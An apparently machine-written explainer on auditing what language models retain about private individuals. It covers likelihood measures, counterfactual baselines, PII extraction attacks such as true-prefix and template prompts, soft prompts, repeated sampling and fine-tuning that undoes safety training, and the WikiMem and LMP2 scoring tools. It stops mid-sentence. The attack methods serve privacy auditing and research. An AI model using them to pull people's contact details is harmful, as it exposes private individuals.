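# Auditing what language models know about private individuals

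## What it means for a model to know something about a person

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train such models on enormous collections of web pages, including staff directories, club newsletters and old forum posts, so the training text names many private individuals. These are people with little or no public record, which excludes public figures and anyone with an entry in an encyclopedia or in Wikidata, the open database that accompanies Wikipedia. An audit for personal data tries to establish what a model has retained about such a person. Asking whether the model "knows" her combines several questions, and evidence that answers one can leave the others unanswered.

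### From training text to probabilities

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) write this as a function that maps a prompt p to a distribution P(· | p) in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*. During training, the developer runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the network, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats. It can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question may get different answers.

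A search engine keeps an index that points to documents, and its operator can delete an entry. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that a language model instead stores information across its parameters, with no direct link back to the training data. The model has no file on any person, so an auditor has to work from the text it produces, the probabilities behind that text, or the numbers inside the network.

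The standard measure built on those probabilities is negative log-likelihood. Take an invented woman, Jane Doe, and suppose that nobody else has her name. After the words "Jane Doe works as a", some model gives the token "night" a probability of 0.02. After "night" it gives "shift" 0.5, and after "shift" it gives "nurse" 0.25. The probability of the whole continuation is the product, 0.0025. Negative log-likelihood adds up the natural logarithms and reverses the sign:

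−(ln 0.02 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.25) ≈ 3.91 + 0.69 + 1.39 = 5.99

A lower negative log-likelihood means the model gives the text a higher probability. Suppose the same model gives the three tokens of "high school teacher" probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.04 and the negative log-likelihood is 3.22, so the model gives the wrong job a higher probability than the right one. This may have nothing to do with Jane, since high school teachers may appear more often in the training text than night shift nurses. Every extra token also adds to the total, so comparisons between texts of different lengths often use the average per token.

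### Facts as triples

To test for particular facts, Staufer breaks each one into a person, a property and a value, as in (Jane Doe, occupation, nurse). A person-fact association is a link of this kind that the model has learned, and Staufer counts it as learned if someone can recover it by querying the model. A recovered link may come from a page about Jane or from what the model learned about people in general, and it may be false. Personal data in European law is broader than these three-part facts, since it covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. It would include a remark that Jane is a tiresome colleague, which has no obvious property and no value that anyone could check.

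### Five claims about one person

Suppose that Jane works nights at a small clinic, that the clinic's newsletter once printed a profile of her with her job and phone number, and that the page is on the web. An auditor might make any of these claims:

- The newsletter page was in the model's training data.
- The model can output a true fact about Jane, such as her occupation.
- The model encodes a fact about her internally but does not output it when asked.
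- The model guesses a fact correctly, for instance that someone called Jane is a woman.
- The model states something false about her, say that she lost her nursing licence.

Even if the page is in the training data, the model may not be able to reproduce what it says. In *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 20 billion parameters whose training data included the Enron emails, a public archive of company correspondence. They gave it people's names and checked whether it produced the matching email addresses. With a prompt laid out like the header of a forwarded message, the model got 109 of 3,294 right, about 3%. With the plain opening "the email address of [name] is", it got one. For phone numbers, the best result was about 1%. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted passages during only the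 first quarter of a training run. Their tests found no memorisation of those passages in the finished model, though they describe the tests as lower bounds on memorisation.

A correct output does not show that the model was trained on a page about the person. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines multilingual models whose training corpus is public, which makes it possible to check who appears in it. The models could produce correct email addresses both for people in the corpus and for people outside it, because the prompts revealed so much of each address. If Jane's address consists of her first name, her surname and her clinic's domain, a prompt that mentions all three already contains nearly the whole address.

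Other outputs leave little doubt that a model has memorized details about a person. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) describes how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued a snippet of web text with one little-known person's work address, email, and phone and fax numbers. GPT-2 could not have worked out the fax number from general patterns in language, and an internet search found the details on only six pages.

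*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that models can hold facts that don't appear in their answers. The team put about 1,700 hard-to-guess questions, such as the name of a person's spouse or a book's author, to three open models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to score whether an answer was right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 40% better on average than any score based on output probabilities, with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. So an auditor who asks a model about Jane's job 1,000 times and never gets "nurse" has not shown that the model lacks the association.

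Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, but without looking inside the models. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also give it in answer to several differently worded questions, including reversed ones ("Where did this band play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at this club?"). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a direct question had missed. The encoding test gives the model about a hundred words of the original page, so somebody auditing what a model knows about Jane could run it only if they already had the newsletter.

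A correct guess is even weaker evidence that a model knows something about a person. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) let 303 EU residents test what GPT-4o produced for their own names. The model reached at least 60% accuracy on 11 of 50 features, including 94.4% for sex or gender, which can often be guessed from a first name alone. Accuracy across all features was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, compared with 28.4% for those who did not. "Jane is a woman" is a true output about Jane, but the model would very probably produce it even if the newsletter had never existed.

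A model can also make false statements about a person, whichever of the other claims are true. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-2 combined real names and events into a false news story about a murder, naming as the culprit someone who was the victim of a different crime. Other false statements need no source. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) reports that models repeatedly gave "+1" as a phone number and "ambidextrous" for handedness, with high confidence. A model that gives a wrong phone number for Jane may still contain the right one and produce it in response to a different prompt.

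### Recall, guessing and the comparison model

A model recalls a fact about a person when it produces that fact because text about the person was in its training data. It guesses when it infers an answer from general patterns, such as which sex usually has a given first name or which jobs are common. Recall and guessing can produce identical output. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues list four possible origins for a correct answer: a memorised record, cues in the context, a combination of indirect details, or population frequencies. They conclude that the output alone is not enough to tell which origin an answer had.

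Researchers have commonly called a training passage memorised if the model completes it with high probability. This can mislead, because a completion may also be likely when the text is simply common. Tiwari and colleagues tested whether the same completions were likely after many unrelated openings. In the largest models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the "memorised" passages were consistent with text that is common anyway.

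Since the difference is one of cause, the natural test is to remove the cause and see what changes. The ideal baseline is a comparison model, trained the same way but without the person's data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this idea into a measurement for a single document x:

mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

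The averages are needed because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data differ a little. For Jane, suppose the earlier figure of 5.99 for "night shift nurse" came from a model whose training data included nothing about her. A second model, trained identically except that its data included the newsletter, gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Its negative log-likelihood is 1.02, which makes the phrase 144 times as probable as before. If repeated runs show the same gap, the newsletter caused it, and the second model's answer counts as recall. If both models give "woman" a probability of 0.97, the newsletter contributed nothing to that answer. There are also intermediate cases, where a page about Jane slightly raises a probability that was already fairly high.

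The formula measures the effect of removing one document, but a person may appear in several. If six websites had copied Jane's profile, removing one copy would barely change the model, and the score would be near zero even though the model still recited her phone number. A comparison model for Jane has to be trained without any of the six copies.

Almost nobody has a version of a model trained without the pages about a particular person. Building one requires finding all those pages in a corpus that outsiders usually cannot see, then repeating the whole training run. Zhang and colleagues avoided retraining for each document by training 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that about 100 models had seen any given document and about 300 had not. But those models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and drew on about two million documents. Tiwari and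 colleagues, also using small models, needed 50 retrained baselines to check 50 passages. No provider will retrain a commercial-scale model for each person who asks.

Hubble, a public set of models, is a rare case in which a comparison model exists. Its models come in pairs, one trained on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus with added texts. These texts include biographies whose details the researchers drew at random from a database. They inserted some biographies once and others up to 256 times. People outside these biographies have no such comparison model, and the largest Hubble corpus has 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family.

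### The model, the system around it, and access to either

A chatbot's answers about Jane may not reflect what its model learned about her in training. The service may run a web search and add the results to the prompt, in which case her job title comes from the live web and may never have appeared in the training data. It may also store notes from earlier chats, where Jane herself may have mentioned her night shifts. Staufer and Morehouse stress that the "memory" settings that let users view or delete such notes do not affect what the model learned in training. An output filter can also block every answer that contains Jane's name while leaving the information about her in the model's parameters. An audit of the model itself therefore needs search and memory switched off, and it may be impossible to tell from outside whether a filter is on.

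What an auditor can see depends on their access to the model. An auditor with black-box access sees only the outputs, and services differ in what they return. In Staufer and Morehouse's tests, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 2.0 returned token probabilities along with their text, while GPT-5, Grok-3 and Cohere's Command A returned only text. Chat services that report probabilities typically do so only for tokens the model generates, so the auditor cannot submit a finished sentence about Jane and read off its negative log-likelihood. White-box access adds the parameters and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes text. The auditor can then score any sentence and train classifiers like the one in *Inside-Out*. White-box access does not include the training data, which many developers keep private even when they publish the parameters, so the auditor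 may still have no way to look up the newsletter.

A model can infer a stranger's traits from text that a user pastes into the prompt even if it has learned nothing about the writer, because the evidence is in the prompt. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) studied this kind of inference with Reddit profiles.

### Why results on public figures may not carry over

Most experiments on what models retain about people use famous people, because their facts are easy to check, and even the lesser-known people in these studies are not very obscure. Staufer compared 100 people with a high web presence and 100 with a low one, all of whom had Wikidata entries. For Llama 3.1 8B, the true value ranked first among the candidates in 38.8% of tests for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. Calderon and colleagues took their rare facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia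 pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of those facts, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited fifth, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. A nurse with one newsletter profile is much more obscure than the subjects of either study, and we can't tell from these figures whether a model would fail to encode her details or encode them but fail to recall them.

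Repetition is a large part of the difference. The web contains thousands of different sentences about a celebrity's life but only one about Jane's. In the Hubble tests, an attacker who already had the rest of a biography could recover a missing detail almost every time once the text had appeared 16 times in the smaller corpus. An attacker who had only the name succeeded considerably less often. A model trained on many paraphrases of a biography did better on name-only prompts than one trained on exact copies, at least for heavily repeated texts.

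Private individuals are also harder to study, since only they can confirm the answers. Participants in a survey by Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues worried most about their phone number, medical conditions and home address. When people later tried the tool, fewer than 3% chose to test phone number or medical condition, so there is least evidence about the details that worry people most. The features the tool measured well were mostly sex, native language, and eye and hair colour, which have few possible values and often correlate with a name. A full date of birth is much harder to guess. Staufer and colleagues put the odds of getting one right by chance at less than 1 in 35,000, yet models often get it right for public figures. The same accuracy score can therefore be good evidence of recall for a film star but very weak evidence for a private individual like Jane.

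## Extracting identifiers by prompting

The most direct way to check whether a model could reveal Jane Doe's phone number is to try to extract it. In an extraction attack, someone prompts a model to output details from its training data, and an auditor then compares the output with the true value. This requires only black-box access to the model. Most published tests look for email addresses and phone numbers, largely because researchers have found few other identifiers in the training data they can inspect.

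Early attacks did not target anyone in particular. To find memorised text in GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of about 200 words each. They selected 1,800 to which the model gave an abnormally high probability, for instance one far higher than a smaller version of GPT-2 gave. Of those, 604 contained text copied word for word from the training data, and about 13% of the memorised examples included names or contact details of people or companies. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked chat products already in public use. *Retracing the Past* (2025) credits them with "divergence" prompts, which disrupt a chat model's usual conversational behaviour and occasionally made models output memorised text. They also showed that fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples) could bypass a product's safety training.

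### What the auditor needs to know first

Lukas, Salem and colleagues, in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), sorted attacks by what the attacker already knows. Some attackers know nothing about the training data and collect whatever the model outputs. Others have a sentence with the identifier missing, and a few also have a list of candidates to rank for a named person. An audit for a particular person has to start from some information about them, and the result depends heavily on how much the auditor has.

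The true-prefix attack uses text from the training document itself. Suppose the clinic newsletter prints two paragraphs about Jane and then her phone number. The auditor prompts the model with the text just before the number and checks whether the model continues with the number. In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) ran this attack for email addresses on GPT-J-6B, an open 6-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes the Enron emails. Success rose with prompt length and levelled off after about 100 tokens. With 150 tokens, the model gave the right address for 21.5% of the people tested. Jane could run this test if she had kept the newsletter, but a stranger with the newsletter would already have her number.

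A template attack needs only a name. The auditor writes a sentence or fragment that includes the name and stops where the identifier would appear. Nakka and colleagues tried four templates, and the one that imitated an email header worked best, retrieving 3.9% of the addresses. Shao and colleagues also got their best results with a template of this kind. The Enron emails contain many such headers, so the template resembled the training text. It might not help retrieve a phone number that appeared in a newsletter. A name alone also doesn't specify which Jane Doe the auditor means.

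People auditing their own data can supply more than a name. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for this case. The person picks one of their details as the target, puts the others into several differently worded prompts that ask for it, and checks the answers for an exact match. If the service reports probabilities for text that the person supplies, they can instead multiply the probabilities of the target's tokens given the prompt. Kim and colleagues say that a model links the details if this product is higher than the probability of the same value without any context.

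Researchers tested OPT-1.3B, an open model whose training data included the Pile, on 10,000 people whose name, phone number, email address and postal address all appeared in the Pile. They also tested for family relationships and universities. On average, the model gave a person's true details a higher probability than details taken at random from someone else, though the difference was not statistically significant for universities. When the prompt included a person's phone number as well as their name, the model produced their exact email address five times as often as with the name alone.

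Some of that gain could come from guessing. A street address narrows down the area code, and a random stranger's phone number will usually have the wrong one. A model that had only learned which area codes belong to which towns would still assign a higher probability to the true number. The test also requires Jane to type the details she wants to protect into the service she is auditing.

Providers can run a stronger version of this test because they have the model's parameters. A model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of such vectors that need not correspond to any words. Kim and colleagues placed 20 adjustable vectors in front of an ordinary prompt and left the model's parameters unchanged. They adjusted the vectors to maximise the probability the model assigned to the correct phone numbers of 128 people in the training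 data, then put the finished vectors in front of prompts about other people. The rate of exact matches rose from 0.0047% with five handwritten templates to 1.3%.

A soft prompt of twenty vectors tuned on 128 people cannot contain strangers' phone numbers, so the model could already produce numbers that the handwritten prompts had missed. When the team replaced the vectors with the nearest real words and used those to prompt a larger OPT model, the average probability of the right number rose about sixteenfold, but exact matches only rose from 14 to 15. An outsider with black-box access therefore gains little from somebody else's soft prompt.

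The last kind of prompt contains no name. Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, gave models an email header with every field left blank, sampled 5,000 continuations and collected everything that looked like an email address or phone number. They checked each item against 86,689 addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from the Enron emails in the models' training data. GPT-J-6B produced an average of 374 real addresses per run. Without the check, the count would have been 4,963, because the model also invents plausible addresses. When they gave a smaller model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, sentences that invited an address, it produced 1,632 email-like strings, of which 27 were in the training data. The team acknowledges that even a verified address may follow a company's naming pattern, so the model could have produced it without memorizing it.

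Generic prompts mostly extract identifiers that occur many times in the training data. Across all 63 runs with three styles of prompt, the seven models produced 1,191 of the 4,422 addresses that appeared at least 50 times, but only 3 of the 1,806 that appeared once. A provider can use this attack to see roughly what a model emits. But Jane's number was printed in one newsletter, so its absence from the output is almost no evidence that the model hasn't memorized it.

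### PII-Scope and repeated queries

PII-Scope compares these attacks on the same people. The usual Enron benchmark has 3,333 people, none of them Enron employees, but only 404 email domains. If an attacker's example addresses share a domain with the people under test, the examples already contain half of the answer. Nakka and colleagues therefore kept one person per domain and removed unclear names, which left 372 people. They gave the attacker the details of 64 and tested the attacks on the other 308. For phone numbers, they tested 436 people.

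Besides the true-prefix and template attacks, they tried three ways of using data on the attacker's 64 people to strengthen a template: giving the model several of their names and addresses as examples, tuning a soft prompt on them, and starting the prompt with training text that preceded one of their addresses. The table shows the results for GPT-J-6B. Each single-query figure is from the best query setting, and the other figures count a person as a success if at least one answer was right.

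| What the auditor starts with | Queries per person | Email: one query | Email: all queries | Phone: one query | Phone: all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only (template) | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Name, and examples from other people | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Name, and a soft prompt tuned on other people | 164 | 8.1% | 21.7% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Name, and training text about another person | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 1.6% | 8.2% |
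| Training text before the person's own identifier | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 4.1% | 11.7% |

For the template attack, the 256 queries consisted of 64 random samples from each of the four templates. The rise from 2.6% to 14.0% means that 43 people's addresses came out at least once, compared with 8 for the best single query. (The 3.9% and 21.5% mentioned above are higher than the single-query figures here because in those tests the software always picked the most probable token.)

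Repeated sampling changes the answer because a model can give a correct value a small probability. Let p be the chance that one answer contains Jane's number. The chance that it misses is 1 − p, the chance that k answers all miss is (1 − p)^k, and so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each query succeeds with probability p = 1%, a single query will probably fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 queries and 92% with 256. If p is 0.1%, the chance with 256 queries is 23%.

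The formula assumes that every answer is an independent draw with the same p. That is reasonable if the auditor sends an identical prompt in a new session each time and the software samples at random. It fails if the service reuses stored answers or the software always picks the most probable token, since the 256th answer will then match the first. If the prompts differ, each has its own p, and the auditor has to multiply the separate chances of missing. Sampling settings can also make p zero. Nakka and colleagues sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so if one token of Jane's number ranks 41st, repeated attempts will never produce the number.

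The formula applies to one person, not to a group average. If all 308 people had had a 2.6% chance of exposure at every query, 256 queries would have extracted more than 99% of the addresses, but they extracted only 14.0%. The chances must therefore be very unequal, with a few people's addresses coming out easily and many hardly ever coming out. An average extraction rate is little help in telling which group Jane is in. Kim and colleagues therefore count the share of people for whom p exceeds 1/k, and describe their details as likely to come out within k queries. By the formula, someone at that threshold has about a 63% chance of exposure within k queries.

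More queries also make it more likely that a predictable address turns up by guessing, even if the model has never seen it. After 256 queries, a stranger has up to 256 candidate addresses and still has to work out which one is real. Phone numbers can't be assembled from a name, and with more queries the template attack recovered them for two people out of 436 instead of one. So part of the 14.0% for email may be guessing. Separating guessing from recall requires controls like those of Luo and colleagues, who varied how much of an address the prompt revealed, or paired models like Hubble.

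### What newer models give up

GPT-J-6B dates from 2021, and PII-Scope covers only base models, which continue text and have not been trained as assistants. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) ran the true-prefix attack on GPT-J, its smaller relatives, and two open model families from 2024, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt was 200 tokens of English web text from the Pile. Llama 3.2 3B correctly completed 388 of 3,000 phone numbers and 329 of 4,695 email addresses. GPT-J-6B, which was trained on these pages, completed 495 phone numbers and 726 email addresses. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not said whether they used the pages. A phone number on a web page may also belong to a business and appear in many places.

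The team then translated the prompts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them. The translated prompts still worked. In Spanish, Qwen2.5 7B gave 227 correct email addresses, compared with 328 in English. Correct phone numbers fell further, to at most 29% of the English count for every model and language. Guessing may explain some of the difference between email addresses and phone numbers too, since a model can assemble an email address from the names and web domains that still appear on a translated page.

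Rewording the text reduced the number of correct identifiers more than translating it did. When the researchers paraphrased the English text, the number of correct email addresses and Twitter handles fell to between a quarter and a third of the original count. Paraphrasing into another language left about a tenth. An auditor who remembers roughly what was in the newsletter about Jane, but not the exact words, is therefore running a much weaker test.

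Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested chat versions of more recent open models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and Qwen3.5-397B (2026). After removing every address that followed an obvious pattern, such as first name, dot, surname, they asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron archive. With ten attempts per question, Qwen3-8B produced 1 of the 200 addresses, Qwen3.5-397B produced 10 and DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31.

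They then used reinforcement learning to train each model on 1,052 trivia questions, rewarding answers that contained the right fact. The questions covered obscure facts from Wikipedia, such as birthdays, and included no email addresses. Afterwards, the three models produced 10, 27 and 74 of the addresses. The pattern was similar when the prompt named nobody and asked for any Enron addresses the model knew. Qwen3.5-397B produced 5 real addresses before this training and 65 after it.

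As a control, the researchers asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and the model they tracked throughout training never produced one. This rules out luck as the explanation for its improvement. It is weaker evidence against educated guessing, because the invented addresses combined a fragment of a name with two digits and may have been harder to guess than some of the real ones. The reported figures also come from the point in training when recall was highest. Even so, a model cannot learn 43 Enron addresses from trivia questions, so DeepSeek-V3.1 must already have contained most of what the first test failed to extract.

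### Fine-tuning on private records

A company may fine-tune a general model on its own correspondence or customer files. Details can then leak from this second body of text too, which is usually much smaller and repeated several times during training. Nakka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on the text of the Enron emails, which it had already been trained on once as part of the Pile. The template attack then recovered 58.1% of the email addresses after 256 queries, up from 14.0%. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 0.5% to 11.2%, which is hard to explain by guessing.

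In that experiment the model learned to reproduce the emails. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, January 2026) examined a less obvious risk, that a model may memorize names that appear only in its training inputs. For example, a hospital might train a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries. Patients' names appear in the summaries but not in the plans, so the model never needs to output a name. The team fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries, 2,553 pathology reports and about 30,000 synthetic financial documents. They then gave the models the 50 tokens that came before a name and checked whether the models produced the right name next. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter.

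The original models serve as a baseline because they had presumably never seen the private hospital records. On the discharge summaries, Llama 3.2 1B got one name right before fine-tuning and one after. With the first letter supplied, it got 25 right before and between 29 and 91 after, depending on the random seed of the training run. But the number of different names it got right did not rise. It was 15 before and between 12 and 15 after. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, got fewer names right after fine-tuning than before.

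In a further test, the researchers framed the prompt as a data-recovery task and counted every output that matched any name in the discharge summaries. The fine-tuned model produced 46,186 matches, but the original model produced 45,637, so the fine-tuned model's result would be misleading by itself.

The evidence of leakage is clearer in the synthetic financial documents, where the number of correctly completed street addresses rose from 577 to 990. The team also found that the model assigned higher probability to the true names in the discharge summaries after fine-tuning, as measured by negative log-likelihood. The model may have memorised the names, or it may have learned how German hospital letters present names in general. A test on names from summaries left out of the training would help to distinguish these explanations. So details that appear only in a model's inputs can leak, but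 in the hospital data the effect was small and varied from one training run to the next.

### When nothing comes out

Suppose an auditor asks for Jane's phone number 256 times and never gets it. Setting the chance of 256 misses to 5% and solving for p gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/256) ≈ 0.012

The auditor can say with 95% confidence that this prompt, with these settings, produces the number less than about 1.2% of the time. A leak rarer than that can still matter in a popular product. Kim and colleagues consider a detail that the model reveals with a probability of 0.01%. If 10,000 users each try ten times, the model is expected to reveal it ten times. An audit of 256 queries would miss this leak more than 97% of the time.

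The bound also applies only to the prompt that the auditor used. With 256 queries per person, GPT-J-6B produced 39.0% of the email addresses when prompted with the original text preceding each address (a true-prefix attack), but only 14.0% when prompted with a name alone. For at least a quarter of the people, the name-only test failed even though the model could produce the address. A failed true-prefix attack is more informative, but only if the auditor has the exact page and knows it was in the training data.

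A chat model that refuses to answer can look as if it doesn't have the information. If a model refuses with probability r and gives the right value with probability q when it does answer, the probability that a query reveals the value is p = (1 − r) × q. Suppose q is 5% for Jane's number. Without refusals, 256 queries are almost certain to reveal it. If the model refuses 90% of the time, p drops to 0.5% and the same audit succeeds 72% of the time. If it always refuses, the audit finds nothing, even though the number is still in the parameters. A refusal isn't evidence that the model has the number either, because a model may refuse just as readily when asked about an invented person. Auditors should count refusals, wrong values and right values separately.

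Before the trivia training in Zhang and Mireshghallah's tests, Qwen3-8B refused 86% of requests for a named person's address and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 9%, so their raw extraction rates don't fairly compare what each has memorised. Refusals also don't explain the effect of the training, because DeepSeek-V3.1 refused exactly as often afterwards but revealed more than twice as many addresses. A provider that monitored only refusals would have missed this increase.

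An output filter hides facts more completely. If it blocks every answer that contains a phone number, an outside tester will measure p as zero, however often the model itself produces Jane's number. But anyone who obtains the parameters can run the model without the filter, and the 2023 work on production models showed that fine-tuning can also undo safety training. An auditor with white-box access can test the chat version without the filter, test the base version too if the developer has kept it, and calculate the probability of Jane's number directly instead of waiting for it to appear.

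## Measuring what a model associates with a name

Extraction attacks suit details with one exact form, such as a phone number. Jane Doe may care just as much about looser associations, such as her job, her religion or the town she lives in. She could ask a model what she does for a living, but it might refuse, or answer "teacher" even if "nurse" was a close second. An auditor can instead give the model the true answer along with many false ones and measure which one it assigns the highest probability. Staufer built a dataset and scoring method called WikiMem to do this with open models. Staufer and Morehouse then adapted it into LMP2, a browser tool that lets people test their own names on a commercial model.

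### How WikiMem scores a fact

WikiMem takes its questions from Wikidata, which stores facts about people in three parts, such as (Jane Doe, occupation, nurse). Staufer kept 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people each, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions. Each property has 11 probe sentences with gaps for a name and a value. One is a plain statement, such as "[name]'s occupation is [value]", and the other ten are paraphrases of it. One language model wrote 50 versions, and another picked the ten that best kept the meaning while varying the wording.

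The false answers also come from Wikidata. For each property, Staufer collected the values of 100 randomly chosen people, so "nurse" is compared with real occupations such as "carpenter" and "philosopher". The software puts each candidate into the same sentence about Jane and computes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the resulting sentence.

Comparing these numbers directly would favour common answers, as when "high school teacher" beat "night shift nurse" in the earlier example. WikiMem therefore scores every sentence again with other subjects in Jane's place. It uses a generic subject, such as "This person", and several scrambled versions of her name, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". The score for a person h and a value v is:

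s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α × mean[NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h̃, v)]

Here h₀ is the generic subject, h̃ is a similar name, and the mean covers all the similar names. The part before α measures how much more likely the value becomes when Jane's name replaces "This person". The part after α measures the average of the same effect for similar names. The constant α weights this correction, and Staufer set it to 1.

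The table works through four candidates with invented numbers.

| Occupation | NLL, "This person" | NLL, "Jane Doe" | NLL, similar names (mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse (true) | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 2.5 − 0.6 = 1.9 |
| teacher | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| singer | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| carpenter | 6.5 | 7.0 | 6.7 | −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3 |

"Nurse" gets the highest score because Jane's name makes it much more likely and the scrambled names barely do. Without any correction, "teacher" would rank first because it has the lowest NLL for Jane, but "teacher" is likely for anyone.

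When α is 1, the generic subject cancels out of the formula, which leaves:

s(h, v) = mean[NLL(h̃, v)] − NLL(h, v)

For "nurse" that is 5.4 − 3.5 = 1.9, the same as before. The generic subject therefore has no effect on the published results, and the whole correction depends on the scrambled names, which are an imperfect control. If a model has learned only that many women called Jane are nurses, "Jane" will make "nurse" more likely and "Enaj" will not, so part of a guess based on the first name will look like an association with Jane Doe herself. Comparing her with other women called Jane would control for the first name better.

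WikiMem counts a fact as memorised if a true value ranks first. If a person has two jobs, either can rank first. WikiMem also treats near-synonyms such as "English" and "British English" as equal.

A separate measure, z*, describes how decisively the true value wins. "Nurse" leads its closest rival by 1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5. The same subtraction for the other candidates, each against its strongest rival, gives −1.5, −1.8 and −2.2. The four margins have a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.46, so:

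z* = (1.5 − (−1.0)) / 1.46 ≈ 1.7

z* cannot exceed 1.73 with four candidates but can reach 10 with 101. Staufer's averages rose from 2.73 for the smallest model, Pythia-410M, to 3.77 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Neither measure gives the chance that a user will see the fact. In the example, "nurse" has an NLL of 3.5, which is a probability of 3%, while "teacher" has a probability of 4.5%. A user who asked about Jane's job would get the wrong answer more often than the right one, even though WikiMem would count "nurse" as memorised.

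### Strict and lenient counting

Staufer tested 15 models on the 100 well-known and 100 lesser-known people, using only five of the 243 properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Models typically scored higher for well-known people. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group, Mistral 7B scored 29.0% and 13.5%, and Pythia-6.9B scored 26.3% and 11.7%. Larger models did not always do better. Llama 3.1 70B scored only 18.7% for the lesser-known group, and Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, had no memorised facts for 46 of those 100 people.

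All these rates depend on how many phrasings must succeed. Suppose "nurse" ranks first in 4 of the 11 probe sentences about Jane. Her occupation scores 36% if the auditor reports the share of successful phrasings, and zero if a majority or all 11 must succeed. If one success is enough, her occupation counts as memorised. Staufer describes the strict rule both as a share of phrasings and as a requirement that all 11 succeed, while Staufer and Morehouse later describe it as a majority rule. The published percentages appear to be shares of phrasings.

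Under the lenient rule, which counts a success in any phrasing, the rate for well-known people in Llama 3.1 8B rises above 80% for every property. Staufer suggests that this rule may be closer to the legal question of whether someone could reasonably retrieve the data. It also gives guesses more chances to succeed. If a model ranked 101 candidates at random, the true one would come first about 1% of the time for one phrasing, but up to about 10% of the time for at least one of 11. The chance is higher still when the false answers are easy to rule out, and Staufer doesn't guarantee that they are equally difficult. Values from Wikidata tend to reflect the lives of notable people, so a model might easily rank "nurse" above "theoretical physicist" for an ordinary person named Jane.

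Since even the lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, the study doesn't establish what rate to expect for someone like Jane, who has none.

### LMP2 and models that hide their probabilities

WikiMem needs the probability of a complete sentence, which chat services don't report for text that a user supplies. LMP2 instead cuts each candidate answer to its first two characters and tells the model to correct the unfinished last word. A model given "Jane Doe's occupation is nu" might answer "nurse".

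For each property, the tool uses the first two characters of the person's true answer and 20 random two-character fragments, with up to five phrasings. One property with one true answer therefore takes up to 5 × 21 = 105 requests. The tool groups the replies by value and ranks them by this score:

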